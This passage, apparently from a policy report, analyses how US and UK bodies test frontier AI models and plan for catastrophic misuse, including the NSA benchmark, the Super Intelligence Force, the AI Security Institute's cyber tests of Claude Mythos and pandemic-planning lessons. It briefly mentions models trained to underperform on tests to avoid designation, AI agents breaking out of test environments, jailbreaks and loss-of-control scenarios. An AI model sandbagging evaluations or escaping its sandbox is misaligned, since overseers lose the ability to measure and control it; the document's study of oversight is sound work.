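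Supporters of the order reply that a public benchmark would help attackers. If the NSA published its test questions, a hostile government could work out which techniques American defenders know about. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the questions and so escape designation. Hickok accepts the first of these points. Supporters also argue that the NSA has skills no civilian body can match, and Cairncross argues that ordinary regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

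These arguments are much stronger for keeping test questions secret than for keeping the framework secret. An attacker would learn little from the rules on who may handle a model, how long the government keeps it and how it chooses partners. When Axios asked why the framework was staying private although the order does not classify it, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official's answer stated a preference without identifying any harm from publication.

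The reported halt to CAISI's publications is even harder to defend on these grounds. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and other accounts said that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The order itself contains no such instruction. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI and to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that CAISI had published findings of serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

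The NSA can share a conclusion without revealing how it reached it, as it did in December. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in current use. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they had assessed the discoveries with the companies and did not identify the affected systems. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA also told agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. Readers had to take the assessment on trust, but they learned that the problem existed and what to do about it.

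The Federation of American Scientists has proposed reducing the need for trust by having research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's benchmark and its results confidentially. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Under the proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

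The plan would catch technical mistakes and make it harder to choose partners as a political favour. It would do less to limit the influence of the NSA's own interests, because the Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense to select the assessors, and many of the centres depend on the department for contracts. An assessor who answered to Congress would be more independent. GAO already audits classified programmes, and its reports on biodefence and nuclear detection have often been the only public evidence of whether an agency carried out its plans.

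## Bodies told to plan for catastrophic risks from AI

Officials need a plan for how to respond if testing shows that a model would help someone make a weapon, and if an attack happens anyway. Since 2022 the United States has assigned this planning to three groups: the Department of Homeland Security with its emergency agency, FEMA; a committee of senior officers and officials in the Department of Defense; and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Defence or intelligence officials run the last two, and neither had published a plan by December 2026.

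| | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | AI Futures Steering Committee | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, December 2022 | Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | White House charter, October 2026 |
| Lead | Homeland Security and FEMA | Deputy defence secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Director of national intelligence |
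| Defence and intelligence role | Defence officials take part in coordination; the Act names no intelligence chief | Nearly all members are defence officials | The intelligence director chairs; a Pentagon official handles incident reporting |
| Main deadline | Risk report by 23 December 2023 | Report by 31 January 2027 | Report within 120 days, or about 12 February 2027 |
| Public output by December 2026 | A risk assessment by RAND | None known | Summaries of meetings |

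### What a working plan would contain

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and co-authors, examines whether the federal government could handle an AI emergency with little time to respond. It considers three cases, in which an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The third case is the clearest example of catastrophic misuse.

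For each case, the paper looks at how well the government could detect, prevent and respond to the threat. The paper draws on counterterrorism, pandemic planning and cybersecurity, where governments already prepare for threats without knowing their details or likelihood.

Detection depends on deciding in advance what information the government would need. In the biological case, most of that information would be in the developer's records. The developer would need to know which events to report and whom to call, and whoever answered would need to be able to quickly reach someone who could judge whether the model's advice would work.

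Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. The paper suggests familiarising national security officials with AI scenarios in advance, or appointing advisers who can brief them quickly. A defence secretary who has to learn what a jailbreak is during an emergency will lose time that a one-hour briefing beforehand would have saved.

The paper recommends considering a specific response plan for each threat. The government might have to halt a model's development or deployment very quickly. To do so, officials might need to know where the main AI data centres are and be able to shut one down.

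Shutting down a data centre would be drastic, because other customers may depend on it, and it would achieve nothing if the attackers already had their own copy of the model. Withdrawing a closed model is easier. The Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's models led to their withdrawal within hours, but it left unclear which officials make such decisions. A plan would settle who can give the order, on what evidence, and how the company can appeal.

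The paper mostly lists what planners should work out and leaves the details to later research. The list is still a useful guide to what a finished plan should cover.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed this Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill, but put civilians in charge. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to do three things, set out in the U.S. Code:

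- Report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk by 23 December 2023, and every ten years after that. The report must include experts' estimates of the likelihood and consequences of these risks over the next 30 years.
- Add an annex to each of the government's main interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.
- Test that strategy in an exercise, led by FEMA, within a year of adding the annex. A report to Congress on the results is due within a year of the exercise.

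The Act's list of subjects includes "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which covers both misuse and loss of control of AI, although the list does not name AI. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* notes that most emergency law deals with events the government already knows how to categorise, such as hurricanes and industrial accidents, whereas this Act covers much rarer and larger ones.

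The Act requires Homeland Security and FEMA to coordinate with senior representatives of a long list of officials, including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the two officials who oversee the Army Corps of Engineers. PolicyRisk's *Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* reproduces the list. The Act gives the Department of Defense no task of its own and does not require the defence secretary to write a threat assessment, reserve any troops or take part in the exercise.

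The list does not include the director of national intelligence, although Homeland Security may add anyone it considers appropriate. An earlier bill in the same Congress would have put the director on a presidential committee on these risks, along with the head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. Unlike the risk from an asteroid, the risk that a group will use AI to make a virus depends partly on who is trying, so estimating it calls for information from intelligence agencies.

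The Act requires planners to assume that American forces cannot add much to the domestic response, whether because they are busy with an armed or cyber conflict or for some other reason. Planners must also assume that the catastrophe has knocked out critical infrastructure and left state and local governments equally affected or largely unable to function. In 2017, auditors asked for similar planning for pandemics, and the Act makes it a legal requirement for catastrophes in general.

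The assumption makes sense for AI misuse, since a foreign government might time a large cyberattack to coincide with a war. It also means the Defense Department could contribute most to the annex by stating what it could not provide.

Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the risk assessment from RAND, a research organisation, which published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. RAND reviewed existing research on six hazards: AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely or more severe. It expected the risk from AI to grow over the following decade, but stressed how uncertain the evidence was.

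RAND's approach suits misuse well, because much of the response to a pandemic would be the same if someone had used a model to make the virus. The report's age is a bigger problem. RAND finished it before several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. The Act requires a new report only every ten years, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too slow for AI, so the next is not due until December 2033.

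It is unknown whether Homeland Security has written the annex or FEMA has held the exercise. The U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex, and the deadline for the exercise depends on the date of the annex, so the department could put off both indefinitely. The Act gives the homeland security secretary no new authority beyond coordinating and preparing the required assessments and reports, so the secretary cannot use it to make the Defense Department contribute.

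On the public record, the defence and intelligence agencies' part in this work meets none of the five markers.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

RAND's work on AI also reached the Senate's defence committee. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, urged national security agencies to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide variety of mental tasks. His testimony, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), listed five problems AGI could cause:

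- a sudden and decisive new weapon;
- a shift in the balance of power between countries;
- help for non-experts who want to make dangerous weapons;
- AI systems that act on their own;
- instability as countries and companies race to build AGI.

Only the third is mainly about catastrophic misuse by individuals or small groups. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, opened it by asking how AI could give the military "an enduring advantage in cyberspace".

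Congress required the defence secretary to create a planning committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. An earlier Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

The committee's members are very senior. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), makes the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs. The members also include the second-ranking officers of the army, navy, air force, marines and Space Force, their counterpart in the National Guard Bureau, the department's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries responsible for purchasing, research, intelligence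 and the budget. The defence secretary can add other parts of the department, which could include the NSA. The law sets aside no seats for FEMA, the health department, the NNSA or ODNI.

Most of the committee's tasks concern the military's own use of AI. It must write a policy for adopting systems more advanced than any that exist today, study how those systems would affect commanders, and write a strategy with safeguards, measurable goals and estimates of the money and people required. It must also forecast how AI will develop, and examine how American adversaries might develop and use advanced AI and how the United States could defend itself.

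The section mentions "misuse" once, in an instruction to write guardrails for AI that the department itself uses. It does not define "adversaries". A terrorist group could count as one, but the committee must assess adversaries' military doctrine and any attempt to build AGI, which suggests Congress was thinking of rival states. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise described the committee's purpose as studying the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

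The committee therefore plans mainly for military advantage and for defence against other countries' AI. That is a proper job for a defence ministry, and some of the work would also help against criminals, since a defence against a foreign government's AI hacking agents might also stop a gang's. But the law does not require the committee to work out what the military would do if a state governor needed help after an AI-assisted attack.

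A strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 told the department's staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its operators intend. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts the memo with another section of the same defence act, which requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits.

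As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The law does not require the department to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that neither has happened. The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it could meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its busy members may be tempted to send subordinates. The Biodefense Coordination Team had similar problems.

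Basumallik and colleagues also see reasons for hope. The department has used committees of this kind to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on his plans for this one, although the topics he suggested concerned competition with China. The law requires the department to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders will be able to assess it. The committee continues until 31 December 2027, so it would have eleven months to put its findings into practice, but it has no further deadlines for doing so.

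According to Lawfare, Section 6601 of the act also directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. This gives the NSA a more specific duty than the Steering Committee to prevent one route to misuse, the theft scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness*.

The bills for fiscal 2027 would give the NSA still more of this work. The House Intelligence Committee's version would expand the AI Security Center and strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats across the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version 14 to 3. That version would increase oversight of how the intelligence agencies use AI, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. The early drafts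 of the defence bill dealt with autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues. None of these reported changes would give the Steering Committee money, staff or a duty to plan for misuse, though the final acts may differ.

The Steering Committee meets only the duty marker so far. It could meet a second when it publishes its report.

### The Super Intelligence Force

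President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. He became intelligence director in July and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

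Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hegseth is also a member. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the Steering Committee, so he could keep the two groups from planning separately.

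The Force rests on a charter from the White House, and Congress has not authorised it. Most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force is to

- report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days;
- review how companies now tell the government about hacks, breaches and other incidents;
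- recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using existing legal powers.

The charter leaves industry with the main responsibility for managing risks. The White House can extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its work to a permanent agency. Clayton is also responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. This is the closest any of the three mandates comes to requiring a response plan for AI misuse.

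The Force also has a competing purpose. Trump's announcement put American leadership in AI first, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", arguing that leading would make the dangers easier to deal with. A lead over China may help with dangers from rival governments, but it does little to stop an American user from misusing an American model. The final report is also supposed to consider the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

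### The Force's first meetings

The Force first met on 15 October and divided its work among three committees. Michael runs the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the companies' accord. These details come from CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

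The Force's members also commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, is to lead it. The study covers three subjects, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026): cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of AI models. The first two include the forms of catastrophic misuse that most worry AI developers. The study is broader than the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking. But because outside advisers are conducting it, it will show little about what the intelligence agencies can contribute.

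Under the accord, the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams that run the controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the White House set dates for these steps after a later meeting with officials. The companies are to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments may reduce the risk of misuse, but the companies and their auditors are responsible for the work.

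### Whether developers should have to report incidents

The Force's most practical task is to improve how developers warn the government. The White House assigned Michael to review and develop ways for them to report "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to CNA. The charter reportedly also covers whether the law should require such reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning to the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

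Voluntary reporting has been slow. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, but often only weeks or months later. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that independent researchers found some of these incidents before the companies disclosed them. Misuse could be harder for outsiders to notice than these losses of control, because a conversation about growing a virus may leave no trace outside the developer's and user's computers.

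A reporting rule would need a threshold, because people try to get past chatbots' safeguards all the time, mostly for trivial reasons, and reporting every attempt would make the few serious ones hard to find. The rule could cover successful attempts to get detailed help with a weapon, along with newly discovered ways around safeguards that work on many dangerous questions. It would also need a deadline. Thirty days might be enough to study a general weakness, but it would be too long if someone had already ordered materials for a weapon.

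After the June restriction on Anthropic's models, developers have some reason to fear reporting weaknesses in their own safeguards and may prefer to fix them quietly. The Force could reduce that fear by promising that a prompt report will not by itself lead to a restriction.

Putting a Pentagon official in charge of this work has advantages, because the Defense Department includes the NSA and Cyber Command, whose specialists could quickly assess a serious hacking technique. But the department also wants to use the models, and Anthropic might hesitate to send details of its weaknesses to a department it was suing. Directive 41 already makes the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security the usual contacts for victims of cyberattacks, so sending reports to one of them would avoid creating another channel.

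When the Force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats gives companies some protection, but CNA notes that it was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, companies might share less information, despite the Force's efforts to encourage disclosure.

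### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review says the task force's duties include coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending priorities for preventing misuse, and serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The memo names foreign governments, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies as possible culprits.

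The task force has a clearer mandate on misuse than the Steering Committee, but its work is mainly law enforcement. Its public description covers investigations, prosecutions and legal guidance, not preparing hospitals or finding a weapon before someone uses it. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges. That could stop two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same suspect. The National Law Review warns that it could also slow investigations, even though the memo does not seem to require the task force's approval. In a fast-moving biological case, the FBI should be able to act first and notify the task force afterwards.

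### Doubts about the Force's powers and resources

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that views of Clayton elsewhere in Washington were mostly positive two weeks after his appointment, and reported that his group was concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

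The June restriction showed that current law can be powerful. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. He expects rules to develop through dialogue with the companies and cites the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models. But banks talk to those regulators partly because the regulators can demand their records and punish them. The Force can only make recommendations, and neither an intelligence director nor a Pentagon research chief has general power over AI companies.

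The White House has also announced no dedicated budget for the Force, and public reports do not show how many people work for it. Clayton's own office has been shrinking. According to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a Bulwark opinion piece critical of the administration, an acting director sent dozens of borrowed staff back to their home agencies in June 2026, less than a year after Tulsi Gabbard announced her reorganisation. The piece accepts that the office had grown too large. A smaller ODNI can still chair meetings, but it would have more trouble writing and updating a response plan for each kind of AI-assisted attack.

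ODNI and the Defense Department each meet one of the five markers, a duty within the Force. There is no public evidence yet that either meets the other four, and chairing a task force does not count as such evidence. If Michael's reporting standards take effect, the Defense Department will have a product, and a change in what developers report would be evidence of influence. A rehearsal would be easy to arrange, even before the 120 days run out. Clayton could ask one developer to send a mock warning late on a Friday and time how long it took to reach someone with the power to act.

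The charter's provision for transferring the Force's work may matter more than the Force's first report. ODNI or the Defense Department could take on the reporting system and the response plans with a permanent budget, but would have the conflicts of interest already visible at the NSA. Homeland Security would be better suited to the response plans, because it runs FEMA and already has the unfinished duty under the 2022 Act. If the White House neither extends the Force nor chooses a successor, nobody will be responsible for carrying out its recommendations.

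## Britain and the European Union

In the United States, civilian testers and intelligence agencies have competed over who should judge frontier models. Britain combined the two early. Its testing body has had intelligence officials among its advisers since 2023, and a GCHQ official later ran it for a time. The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI developers than Britain, but its treaties leave national security to the member states, and it has no service of its own that collects intelligence.

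### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce of AI researchers inside its science department, so that companies would not be the only judges of their own models. When the chairman, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced an advisory board that put AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio alongside three senior security officials: GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler; the deputy national security adviser, Matt Collins; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, Alex van Someren.

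The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers, and Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the advisory board. A seat on an advisory board does not by itself meet any of the five markers, but the agencies' involvement grew.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. It would also keep studying whether AI systems themselves could become dangerous.

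Later that year Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In the United States, TRAINS brings the agencies together with CAISI, but none of them has publicly lent CAISI a director.

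The institute is still a civilian body that answers to ministers. It has no regulatory power, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

### What the security agencies contribute

GCHQ's most visible contribution comes from its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and the public on cybersecurity. The NCSC worked with the AI Security Institute on the advice in the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers using AI to make systems harder to attack and to detect threats sooner. The two bodies are also working out how Britain should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government expects such an incident to spread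 faster and further than the emergencies it usually plans for.

The NCSC's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to search government software for flaws, and found hundreds of possible ones in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest reporting year and classed 80 of the attacks as nationally significant. It thinks criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

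Because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain has the same conflict of interest over software flaws as the United States. GCHQ runs the British process for deciding which flaws to disclose and gives the head of the NCSC a senior role in it. The American process at least puts the Commerce and Treasury Departments on the board that decides.

The national security budget pays for some of the research. In November 2024 the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across departments (LASR, 2024). The laboratory's partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the institute and two universities. Much of its work seems to overlap with the institute's, according to *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*.

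The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, handles some of the country's most dangerous chemical and biological agents at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's scientists work closely with Dstl to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning skills that could help someone make a medicine or a weapon. Dstl's chemists can tell whether a model's instructions would work, but the government has not published how many people Dstl assigns to this work or what they have found.

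The Home Office, the interior ministry, works with a criminal misuse team that Kyle created inside the institute. The team's work includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which fall outside catastrophic misuse. The Home Office also leads British counterterrorism policy, so it would play a large part in dealing with anyone planning an AI-assisted attack.

On 5 December 2026, MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, told a conference in Qatar that the service and its partners were tracking the risk that AI could speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or help people attack critical infrastructure and encryption. LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI* quotes the passage in full. The speech is unusually direct evidence that MI6 treats this as one of its tasks, but she did not describe a team, an assessment or a decision that had changed as a result.

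GCHQ is an active participant by the five markers. It has a specific duty through the NCSC, has supplied staff, and has produced guidance and tools. It is not known whether it has held rehearsals or influenced developers. The Ministry of Defence and MI6 are nominal participants on the public record, although secrecy probably hides more of their work than of the NCSC's.

### The institute's tests of Mythos

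In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model that American agencies later used on their own classified systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level versions of this task, which no model could complete before April 2025.

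The second kind was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a whole company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a separate simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it could attack the machinery.

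The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the model, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed that the model could take over a small, badly defended network once someone had given it access, but did not show whether it could attack a well-defended one. The institute also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

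In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

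A company deciding how urgently to improve its defences can use results like these. The institute published its scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the reasons for caution while a GCHQ official was its director. That weakens the argument that a testing body with close ties to an intelligence agency must work in secret, as the NSA does with its benchmark and CAISI has reportedly begun to do. The institute may still keep its most sensitive findings private, and outsiders cannot tell how many there are.

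### Dependence on American developers

British testers need access to models that American companies build, and they lost some of that access in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. De Zoete told the chairman of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

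Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The NSA's director must consult the head of that office about covered frontier models.

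ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that access had returned by mid-October, but the episode showed how easily Washington can interrupt British testing. GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence since the 1940s, but this did not prevent the interruption. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that Britain has since arranged to exchange sensitive reports on AI with Canada through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This may help Britain learn about threats, but Canada cannot supply models that American companies are withholding.

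A law requiring developers to provide models for testing would give Britain more control, though an American company might delay its British release rather than comply. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. In October ministers said they would consider stronger rules on incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

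The government has been quicker to spend money. It promised the institute an additional £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The following month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He also asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This suggests the institute has influence at the top of government, but the letter was mainly about losing control of AI.

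### The Joint Biosecurity Centre

Britain had already tried using intelligence methods in a civilian emergency. In May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, the government created the Joint Biosecurity Centre to analyse outbreaks and advise on a five-level alert system. The government modelled it on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which brings officials from many agencies together at MI5, the domestic security service, and sets the national terrorism threat level. Tom Hurd, a senior counterterrorism official at the Home Office, first led the centre. Clare Gardiner, who had worked at the NCSC and had a background in epidemiology, soon replaced him.

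The comparison with terrorism had some merit, because analysts in both fields have to combine incomplete reports from many places and give ministers a judgement before they can be certain. But terrorism analysts work largely with secret information, whereas most of the evidence about Covid-19 came from tests, hospitals and laboratories. Security officials could help organise this evidence but had no special access to it.

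The new centre also had less authority than its model. The terrorism centre sets the threat level independently of ministers, whereas the biosecurity centre made a recommendation to the chief medical officers of the four British nations, who then advised ministers. The government eased the lockdown in England further on 1 June 2020 with the alert still at level four, although its published plan had linked easing to the alert level. The centre recommended level three on 19 June, and the medical officers agreed. In January 2021, the medical officers raised the alert to its highest level on the centre's advice, the same day the prime minister announced another lockdown for England. It is hard to say how much the advice contributed to the lockdown decision, since hospitals were already filling up.

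The UK Health Security Agency absorbed the Joint Biosecurity Centre in 2021. The centre had been useful enough to keep, but the government moved its work from security officials to public health. The October 2026 budget gave £100 million to a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will need a clear division of work with the health agency to avoid the uncertainty that the centre faced in 2020.

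### The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report

The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza and on coping with large numbers of deaths, and given too little thought to stopping a disease from spreading. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers never properly put it into practice when Covid-19 arrived.

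Officials had found some of the problems through exercises. In 2016 they rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. Britain had not finished acting on many of the lessons from Cygnus when Covid-19 arrived. American auditors found much the same pattern in biodefence exercises, so the problem was not unique to Britain.

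The inquiry also criticised making a single department responsible for each type of emergency. The health department led on pandemics but could not direct schools, borders or the economy. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, lead in emergencies that affect the whole country. It also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outsiders to challenge official plans, and an independent body to check preparedness.

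These findings suggest that closeness to the security agencies does not guarantee good plans. Before the pandemic, the staff who coordinated emergency planning already worked in the national security part of the Cabinet Office, yet they relied on too narrow a scenario. In autumn 2025 the government held a much larger pandemic rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, which met one of the inquiry's demands. Ministers could have the next exercise include a virus made with an AI model's help, so that the NCSC, Dstl and the institute would have to work with health officials.

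### How British forces help civilians

The armed forces help in domestic emergencies under an arrangement called military aid to the civil authorities. A civilian body requests help through a government department, and a defence minister normally has to approve the request. The usual conditions are that there is a clear need to act, that other public bodies and private firms cannot do the job in time, and that the requester lacks the necessary people, skills or equipment. The Ministry of Defence generally charges for the help but may waive the charge when lives are at risk. Britain has no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act, but soldiers who help the police remain subject to ordinary law and do not acquire police powers.

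During Covid-19 the Ministry of Defence prepared a force of about 20,000 people, who helped to build temporary hospitals, deliver supplies and run test sites. Like most American military support, the force drew on people with other jobs. A few specialist services are more permanent, such as the army's help for police with bomb disposal.

The poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018 is a better guide to a chemical attack. Dstl identified the substance as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, but could not say precisely where it came from. The government combined the laboratory's result with intelligence to conclude that Russia was responsible. Police led the investigation, and the armed forces sent about 180 people in the first days to help remove contaminated vehicles and objects. Decontaminating the city took about a year.

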